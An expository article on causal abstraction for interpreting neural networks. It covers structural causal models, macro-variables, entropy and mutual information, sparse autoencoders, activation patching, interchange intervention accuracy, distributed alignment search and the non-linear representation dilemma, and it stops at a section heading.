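# Causal abstraction and information-based macro-variables in trained neural networks

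## Describing a neural network at more than one scale

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, whose connection strengths are learned from data. Someone can inspect every number in a trained network and still be unable to explain how it reaches its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this. Its researchers often look for a coarser description in which a few variables, each computed from many neurons, work together like the steps of an understandable procedure. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a description correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's internal state. A second line of work uses information theory to choose the coarse variables without a human proposing them first.

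### A network as a causal system

In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An input determines the activations of the first layer, these determine the second layer's, and so on to the output.

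A very small network from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, makes a good running example. It has four inputs, and its task is to decide whether two pairs match, in the sense that both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal ones. Two neurons in its first hidden layer handle the first pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

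Let the inputs be 0 or 1. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. The input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the input (0, 1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.

A program that runs the network can both read and overwrite h₁. If it replaces h₁ = 1 with 0 on the input (1, 0), the later layers compute what they would have computed for an equal pair. Large models allow the same access. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can test claims about the structure of networks with much stricter experiments than claims about weather or economies.

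The standard formalism for such experiments is the structural causal model. It contains a set of variables, an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over noise that the model does not explain. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example whose variables are two light bulbs, B₁ and B₂, and the presence of light in a room, L.

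B₁ = E₁,  B₂ = E₂,  L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃)

The three noise terms are independent fair coin flips, and E₃ stands for daylight through a window. The room is dark only if all three flips come up 0, so the chance of light is 7/8. Removing the first bulb is the intervention do(B₁ = 0), which replaces the equation B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The chance of light then falls to 3/4. With both bulbs removed, it is 1/2.

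Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. An observer who finds the room dark can infer that B₁ is off, but forcing the room dark, do(L = 0), reveals nothing about B₁, which is still on half the time. Rubenstein and colleagues treat the list of permitted interventions as part of the model. Their list contains only the removal of bulbs, because the imagined room has no curtains.

A trained network fits this form directly. Its activations are the variables, its layer formulas are the equations, and in an ordinary deterministic network only the input is random.

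### Micro-variables and macro-variables

A litre of gas holds about 10²² particles. Their positions and velocities are micro-variables, the variables of the detailed description. Temperature and pressure are macro-variables, which physicists compute from many particles at once. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps the detailed description to the coarse one. It usually groups micro-variables and merges the joint states of each group into fewer macro-states. It may also leave out some micro-variables.

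Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, note that setting the micro-variables fixes the macro-variable, but not the other way around. For example, the particles of a gas can be in enormously many different states at the same temperature. Heating the gas to 300 kelvin is a sensible intervention only because, for the purposes at hand, it does not matter which of those states results.

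How a macro-variable combines lower-level variables often matters. Researchers once thought total blood cholesterol caused heart disease, but their diet experiments gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that the results conflicted because total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

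Even the direction of causation between macro-variables can depend on how one intervenes. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a toy system in which X₁ determines Y₁ and Y₂ determines X₂. The macro-variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Raising the X average by changing X₁ also changes the Y average, but raising it by changing X₂ does not. Changing Y₂ changes both averages, so Y appears to influence X.

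The small network shows the same difficulty. Let S be a macro-variable that equals 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise. On every input, S records whether the first two items are the same. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give S = 0, and merging them is harmless because the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in both cases. But if someone overwrites both neurons with 0.5, they are equal, so S = 1, while their sum is 1, so the later layers respond as if the items were different. No input can produce this state, because at least one of the two neurons is always at zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard handle such cases by defining the coarse-graining only on activations that actual inputs can produce. That choice is reasonable, but a claim that S is "the" variable the network computes depends on it.

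### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The automatic methods for finding macro-variables rely on three quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before one sees its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. One flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three flips have 3 bits. A flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

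Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin and misreports the result one time in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information between the report and the coin is 0.53 bits. Two unrelated coins have a mutual information of zero.

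A group of variables can carry information that none of its members carries alone. If fair coin flips choose the inputs of the small network, h₁ and h₂ each give 0.31 bits about S separately, for a sum of 0.62, but together they give the full bit. Several proposed methods for finding macro-variables search for this surplus.

The third quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution P is from a reference distribution Q:

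D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If P is the 90% coin and Q is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With the roles exchanged it is 0.74 bits, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from what it would be if they were independent. Entropy, as *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) notes, is a constant minus the divergence from the uniform distribution. For a coin the constant is 1 bit, so the biased coin's entropy is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

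None of these formulas contains a do() operator. In the room with two bulbs, B₁ and L share 0.14 bits of mutual information, but this measure is symmetric, so it doesn't show that bulbs cause light rather than the reverse. To learn the direction, the experimenter has to intervene. Setting B₁ from outside by a coin flip leaves the mutual information at 0.14 bits, while setting L that way reduces it to zero because the bulb no longer influences L. Effective information, one of the best-known scores for choosing a scale of description, uses this kind of randomized intervention.

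### Features and circuits

In interpretability research, one candidate for the right variables is the feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the basic unit of a network and that they correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. The paper's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and include neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, such as one in which detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. The word "feature" is now often used more loosely to mean any property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, whatever form the representation takes.

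Single neurons turned out to be poor units for describing a network, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) adopts as a hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own direction. These directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few are active at a time.

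This picture relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the hypothesis into the claims that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a vector's length gives the intensity of its concept. In a familiar example, adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

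The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. The weak version, that some features are linear, has a great deal of support but is hard to refute. The survey also describes a case in which whether a feature appeared linear depended on how it was defined. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers distinguished black stones from white with 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

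A sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for finding such directions without naming them in advance. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a vector h of d activations and turns it into a longer list z of m numbers, the latents, with m usually much greater than d. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and each column of the matrix D is one direction in activation space. Training minimises

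‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most latents to zero on any given input, with strength λ. The result is a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

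Each latent is a macro-variable because the encoder computes it from many neurons. But the dictionary contains more latents than there are neurons, and the latents draw on overlapping groups of neurons. In a gas, by contrast, temperature and pressure replace 10²² particles with a few numbers. Older theories of causal abstraction allowed each micro-variable to belong to at most one macro-variable, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory largely to cover features that share neurons.

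### Score, validity and meaning

An information measure turns the search for macro-variables into an optimisation problem, in which one scores many coarse-grainings and keeps the highest-scoring one. But a system can contain striking structure that plays no part in the effect of interest. Chalupka and colleagues showed this with a simulated population of 100 neurons. Images with a horizontal bar tended to make half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and images with a vertical bar tended to make the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm. The other half did not respond to the images and fired in a rhythm of its own half the time. Grouping the recordings by similarity would have split every true class in two because of that irrelevant rhythm. The researchers instead grouped recordings by how probable each image made them, so the irrelevant rhythm no longer affected the classes. *Validating Causal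 Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that information-theoretic criteria measure which information is present, but not how the system uses it.

A description can pass a causal test and still be a poor explanation. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network passes any such test perfectly, because it is the network, but it explains nothing to a human reader. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a causally faithful mapping can also explain poorly if it is so contrived that it doesn't help predict what the network will do on new inputs. Conversely, a label such as "this feature detects sentiment" can convince people, and even predict when the feature is active, although the model uses a different mechanism to make its decisions about sentiment. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability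 in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence for each kind of claim.

A macro-variable can be high-scoring, causally valid or meaningful, and these are separate properties. It is high-scoring if some information measure ranks it above the alternatives. It is causally valid if setting it has the effects that the coarse description predicts, whichever of the micro-states allowed by that description is used to set it. It is meaningful if a person can say what property of the input or step of the computation it stands for, and that statement holds up on new cases. An automatic search guarantees at most a high score, and how often high-scoring variables are also causally valid or meaningful is an empirical question.

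## When a high-level model is faithful, and how this is tested

To test whether a macro-variable is causally valid, a researcher needs two causal models and a translation between them. The low-level model is the network. The high-level model is a short program that the researcher proposes to describe what the network does, with one variable for each step. Causal abstraction sets an exact condition for the program to be faithful, and experiments can estimate how closely a trained network meets it.

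### The commuting diagram

The translation has two parts. The abstraction map τ takes a complete state of the network and returns a state of the high-level model. Another map, ω, takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the high-level model. There are then two ways to work out the high-level result of an intervention i. One can carry out i on the network, let the network finish, and summarise its final state with τ. Or one can translate i with ω, carry out the translated intervention on the high-level model, and let that model finish. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two results agree for every permitted intervention:

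τ(state of the network after i) = state of the high-level model after ω(i)

Mathematicians draw this condition as a square of arrows and say that the square commutes, meaning that both paths from one corner to the opposite corner give the same result.

Suppose the small network that compares two pairs receives (1, 0) as the first pair and (1, 1) as the second. Then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so S = 0, and the network outputs "no match". If someone overwrites both neurons with 0, the later layers compute what they would if the first pair were equal, and the output changes to "match". The corresponding high-level intervention, do(S = 1), also changes the output to "match", so the square commutes for this intervention.

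Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their definition for noisy systems, so they compare probability distributions instead of single states. They call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted low-level intervention i, the distribution of τ(X) under i equals the distribution of the high-level variables under ω(i). They also require every high-level intervention to be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that someone could in principle carry it out. Finally, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by setting further variables, their translations must not conflict.

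They use a small example to show why order matters. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and the macro-variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal to 1, and setting both to 0 makes Y equal to 0. Translating these interventions as do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0) would give the correct distribution in every case. But an experimenter who has set X₂ to 0 can get from the first intervention to the second by also setting X₁ to 0, while in the high-level model they would have to undo do(Y = 1) before applying do(Y = 0).

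Rubenstein and colleagues also proved a condition under which averages are legitimate macro-variables. In their linear system, a group of causes influences a group of effects, and experimenters always set a whole group at a time. The two groups' averages form an exact transformation if every cause has the same total effect on the second group. A given increase in the average of the causes then has the same total effect, whichever causes the experimenter raises. LDL and HDL cholesterol do not meet this condition because they have opposite effects.

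### Constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues require only that a suitable ω exists. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) instead derives ω from τ. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one if τ maps the network states still possible under the first exactly onto the high-level states still possible under the second. A high-level model is a τ-abstraction if the square commutes under this ω, τ reaches every high-level state, and ω reaches every permitted high-level intervention. The abstraction is strong if every conceivable high-level intervention is permitted.

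In a constructive abstraction, τ must also determine each high-level variable using only that variable's own cell of low-level variables. The cells do not overlap, and an additional cell holds the low-level variables that the description leaves out. In the small network, the cell for S contains h₁ and h₂.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, in which clusters of low-level variables do not correspond to single high-level variables. These are counterexamples to the conjecture only if they meet its technical conditions.

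Work on neural networks mostly uses constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the paradigmatic notion and especially useful for AI models. One reason is that it gives each variable of the program a location in the network. Another is that the program can have far fewer connections than the network. Even if every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, one of the program's variables may have no influence on another. Beckers and Halpern thought constructive abstraction was the cleanest of their definitions, but expected the weaker ones to suit some applications better.

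Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can build any alignment of this kind in three steps: drop some variables, merge each remaining group into a single variable, and merge some of the values of those variables. The last step can easily go wrong, as one of their own examples shows. It is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

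For the input (5, 2), z = ½(3 + 0 + 7) = 5. The abstraction drops y₃ and merges y₁ and y₂ into one variable that records only which input is larger. The resulting program returns x₁ if it is larger and x₂ otherwise. This is correct on every input, and the paper presents it as a constructive abstraction. But suppose the input is (5, 2) and someone overwrites y₁ and y₂ with 0 and 2, the values they take on the input (1, 3). The program now returns the second number, 2, while the network returns ½(0 + 2 + 7) = 4.5, because the network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, which the merged variable discards. The program therefore faithfully describes the network's input-output behaviour, but not how the network responds when someone changes its internal state.

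### Swapping in a state from another input

The standard experiment for detecting such failures is the interchange intervention, often called activation patching. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y in a chosen group of neurons, L, and then adds z.

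1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
4. Do the same in the high-level model, where do(S = 9) on the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12, and compare the two outputs.

If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. Other hypotheses about L predict different outputs. If L carried only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L carried the entire sum and the network read its answer from L, the output would be 15. If the later layers did not use L, the output would stay at 6.

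The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the outputs agree for every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the location that carries z, the program is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the inputs to construct the part of τ that maps L to S, so nobody has to know in advance how L encodes S. They assign each pattern of activations at L the value that S has on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same pattern but have different values of S, the abstraction fails. Patterns that no input produces get no value. Interchange interventions therefore never set h₁ and h₂ in the small network to 0.5, the case that made S ambiguous. These interventions can still take the network outside its normal operation, because they can combine a pattern from one input with a state of the other neurons that never occurs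 alongside it.

The experiment can reveal variables that are present in a network but don't affect its output. Researchers often look for a variable by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built an adding network with three hidden neurons that compute x + y, x + y + z and z, but whose output depends only on the middle one. A probe can predict x + y perfectly from the first neuron. Yet replacing that neuron's base value of 3 with the source value of 9 leaves the output at 6 instead of changing it to 12.

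### An early test on language models

Geiger, Lu and colleagues later used interchange interventions on models trained for natural language inference, in which models classify whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped logical procedure produced the correct answers by finding the relation between matching phrases and combining these relations step by step. On the hardest version of the test, BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 88.5% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, reached 46.3%.

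The researchers tested whether BERT had learned something like the tree. For each phrase in it, they wrote a high-level model that computes the phrase's relation and then the final answer. They sampled 1,000 sentence pairs and tried the swap on all million ordered combinations, at many candidate locations. They then searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the high-level model predicted. At least one swap in the set had to change the answer, because a set in which the answer never changes would provide little evidence. For almost every phrase, they found a substantial set for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. The best location for the relation between the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations, although probes found the same relation at nearly every one.

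This was good evidence that BERT used some of the intermediate relations, at least on those subsets of examples. It was weaker evidence that networks learn such structure on their own, because the researchers had also trained BERT to label the relation between each pair of phrases. Without these extra labels, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The labels cannot fully explain BERT's results, though, since the LSTM was trained with them too.

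### Average errors and worst cases

Trained networks seldom pass every test, so researchers need to measure how far an abstraction is from exact. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a general measure that depends on three choices: a way to score the similarity of two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the scores into one number.

The choice of statistic can greatly change the measured error. One of their examples compares a low-level model that adds whole numbers with a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The map τ rounds every number down to the nearest ten. For 17 + 15, the low-level sum is 32, which τ rounds to 30, but the high-level model adds 10 + 10 and gets 20. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to at least 10. If all last digits are equally likely, that happens for 45% of pairs, so the average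 error is 4.5, while the worst-case error is 10.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, show that under certain conditions an approximate abstraction can be split into two steps, first replacing the low-level model with a different one and then abstracting that model exactly. They measure the error of an approximation by its worst case, while research on neural networks nearly always uses the average. An average is easier to estimate from a sample, but it can hide a failure on rare inputs, and it depends on the input distribution. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that safety may require an interpretation that is perfectly faithful on some kinds of input, which an average over all inputs would not guarantee.

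### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual average is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps)

An IIA of 1 means every swap in the test had the predicted effect. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is simply the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree.

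The chance level depends on the task. If the output is yes or no and the predicted answers are evenly balanced, random guessing gives an IIA of 0.5, but a location that does nothing can score higher. Suppose the high-level model answers yes only if two binary inputs p and q are both 1, all inputs are equally likely, and the experimenter swaps p. Half of the time q is 0, so the answer is no whatever happens to p. In half of the remaining cases, the base and source have the same p, so the swap should not change the answer. A location that the network ignores would therefore reach an IIA of 0.75. A score of 0.8 would be very weak evidence in this task, but fairly strong evidence in a task with a chance level of 0.5. Balancing the data removes most of this problem, as does counting only swaps that should change the answer.

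### When a variable is spread across neurons

A low IIA does not show that the network lacks a variable, because the experimenter may have looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q,  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

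The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 if p and q are both 1, and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The natural hypothesis, that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q, fails for the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Replacing p with its value from the source input should change the output to yes. But h₁ on the source input is 0.60 and h₂ on the base input is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output is still no.

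The hypothesis fails only because of the choice of coordinates. The two formulas rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, which mixes p and q in both neurons. If the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

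The rotation is an example of an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes a layer so that each high-level variable has its own coordinates. A distributed interchange intervention applies φ to the activations for the base and source inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to neuron activations. The high-level model is a distributed abstraction of the network if it is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network. The cells no longer overlap, although each may depend on every neuron in the layer.

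A coordinate of a rotated layer can be treated as a variable that one can intervene on. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues justify this using two properties of ordinary interventions. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and if someone sets the same variable twice, only the later setting counts. They prove that any family of operations with the right structure of this kind behaves like ordinary interventions on some set of variables. For example, one can treat the tens digit of a stored number as a variable in its own right, even though an operation that changes only that digit does not replace the entire number.

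### Distributed alignment search

In the example, the correct angle was easy to find from the formulas, but in a trained network the experimenter has to search for it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks.

The experimenter first chooses a high-level model and a layer of the network. The alignment map is φ(h) = Rh, where h is the vector of activations and R is an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects without stretching, so the map loses no information and is easy to invert. The experimenter also decides in advance how to divide the new coordinates among the high-level variables. In a layer of 16 neurons, for example, the first eight coordinates might belong to one variable and the other eight to another. DAS optimizes the directions of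 these coordinates but not how many each variable gets.

Training then uses many combinations of a base input and one or more source inputs. For each combination, the high-level model supplies the answer y* that the network should give after the swap. The experimenter carries out the distributed swap with the current R and adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss(R) = −Σ log p_R(y* | base, sources)

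Here p_R is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted answer after the swap. The loss is zero if the network always gives that answer probability 1. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, and only R changes.

DAS searches for the rotation that makes the hypothesis succeed, so IIA on the training examples can be misleadingly high. The experimenter should therefore measure IIA on combinations of inputs not used in the search. A good result on these shows that the rotation works on similar new examples, but not that it would work on very different inputs.

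Gradient descent also makes the search feasible. Geiger, Wu and colleagues estimated that trying every choice of 16 neurons from a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds on the same task.

### Hierarchical equality

That task was hierarchical equality, a larger version of the running example. The input is two pairs of objects, with each object represented by a random vector. Psychologists have long used this task to study whether people and animals can reason about relations between relations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers until its accuracy was perfect, even on objects it had never seen.

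The three high-level models compared here all give the right answer on every input. The first computes whether the left pair is equal and whether the right pair is equal, then compares the results. The second has an intermediate variable only for whether the left pair is equal. The third stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step. The IIA values below are for the first hidden layer, and chance is 0.5. The DAS values are the best across several layer and subspace sizes.

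| Method | Both equality relations | Left relation only | Identity of first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Brute-force search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The network therefore appears to compute the two equality relations, but not in separate groups of neurons. A researcher who tested only groups of neurons would have found little sign of the relations. The results also distinguish between high-level models that ordinary accuracy tests could not tell apart. In the second hidden layer, the best IIA for both relations was only 0.67, probably because the network had already started to combine them.

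Geiger, Wu and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for the left relation merely stored the objects. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity within those coordinates, and it reached an IIA of at most 0.51. They concluded that the network represents equality itself and discards the objects.

The published IIA values are for the training data, even though 19,200 combinations were set aside for testing. This weakness in the reporting probably makes little difference here, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has at most 120 free parameters and one of 32 has at most 496, far too few to memorise 640,000 training examples.

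A search might also succeed in a network that has learned nothing, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the task was at chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks. But IIA began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a large random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can find. A high IIA is therefore more convincing if the same search fails on a random network of the same size. These results are for linear maps, and non-linear maps give the search much more freedom.

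### Larger language models

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to a version of BERT that had learned a simpler kind of language inference. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the inference. The proposed high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second.

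In BERT's ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 coordinates for each variable, while the neuron-by-neuron alignment reached 0.51. But when the researchers searched within the coordinates aligned to the word-entailment variable, they found that these split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The coordinates stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment relation. Interpreting the variable as an abstract relation was therefore wrong, even though the high-level model predicted every swap correctly.

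The published figures are again for training data, which is a more serious concern here because the rotation has so many free parameters that some of the fit could be memorisation. A rotation of BERT's 768 coordinates has up to 294,528 free parameters, and the researchers trained it on 24,000 examples for the model with both variables and 10,000 for the others. They also created separate test sets of 1,000 to 1,920 examples, and results on those would have been more informative.

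The fixed partition is another obstacle in large models, because the experimenter doesn't know in advance how many coordinates a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS and used it on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. The method learns the boundaries between the groups of coordinates together with the rotation, so the experimenter doesn't have to repeat the search for each possible group size. At first, a coordinate near a boundary can take part of its value from the source and part from the base, which lets gradient descent move the boundary gradually. The computation required for the search grows with the number of high-level variables, whereas for ordinary DAS it also grows with the number of dimensions.

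### What the outputs leave out

Unlike the commuting diagram, which compares complete high-level states, IIA compares only outputs, so it can be 1 even when intermediate variables have the wrong values. Suppose someone describes the adding network with a longer program that computes S = x + y, copies S into T, and outputs T + z. They align S with the neurons that the network uses, and T with a neuron that also computes x + y from the input but has no effect on the output. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping S gives the correct output of 12. According to the program, T should now be 9, but the neuron aligned with T still holds 3. If the experimenter swaps only S, IIA is 1 and the mistake goes unnoticed. Swapping T would reveal it, because the output would stay at 6 when it should be 12.

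Coarse outputs hide more errors than detailed ones. If the network output only whether the sum exceeds 10, a location that encoded 8 instead of 9 would still pass this test, since 8 + 3 and 9 + 3 are both above 10. Many published tests use yes-or-no answers. A researcher can partly make up for this by testing many inputs close to the boundary between the two answers, or by reading the intermediate variables directly after each swap.

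IIA also does not test interventions on neurons that are not aligned with any variable in the high-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to compute hierarchical equality, with three possible shapes as objects and 81 possible inputs. The network matches the high-level model under every swap of one or both equality variables, including all 531,441 combinations of a base input and two source inputs. But their alignment omits the second hidden layer, and overwriting that layer could change the network's answer without any corresponding change in the high-level model. The high-level model still counts as an abstraction because they permit interventions only on the inputs and the aligned neurons. In a trained network, unaligned neurons may also be in the same layer as aligned ones. These neurons keep their base values during a swap, so finding out whether they matter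 requires perturbing them directly, which is called an unmapped-variable test.

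## How much freedom the map between levels may have

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the definition of a distributed abstraction allows any invertible alignment map φ, however complicated. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that invertible re-descriptions combine with other exact transformations, so an abstraction of a network carries over to any re-described version of it.

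*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map φ between levels may be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every program that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Saying that a network runs a particular program would then add nothing to saying that it gives the right answers.

### Why every program fits

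The theorem assumes the following:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. This is true of text and digital images, but not of vectors of real numbers.
2. Every layer is injective: different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer can lead to every output. For each possible answer, some pattern of activations in that layer makes the later layers choose it without a tie.
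4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the program its own neuron, in the order in which the program computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if rounding error is ignored. The third assumption can fail in language models because some words may never be the top choice, whatever the activations, but this seems to be rare.

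The adding network shows how the proof works. Suppose it chooses its answer from a list of possible sums, and has a layer of two neurons in which each of the 1,000 inputs produces a different pattern. Let φ map the pattern for (1, 2, 3) to the pair (123, 123), the pattern for (4, 5, 6) to (456, 456), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the entire input, so either one determines S = x + y. Let the first coordinate stand for S.

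Swapping S from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives (456, 123). No input produces this pair, so the activations it stands for are not yet fixed. The pair determines both inputs, and therefore the program's predicted answer, 9 + 3 = 12. φ⁻¹ only needs to send the pair to an unused activation pattern on which the later layers output 12, such as one very close to the pattern for (3, 4, 5). The third assumption guarantees that a suitable pattern exists. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many patterns around it give the same answer, while there are only countably many swaps, so an unused pattern is always available. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

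A different program might store x alone and add all three numbers at the end. For the same swap, it predicts 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and we can make it fit the network by choosing a φ that sends (456, 123) to a pattern that yields 9. In both cases, φ carries out the program's computation, and the network only turns the chosen pattern into an answer.

This φ requires complete knowledge of the inputs and the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they tried to learn one.

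### Fitting programs to untrained networks

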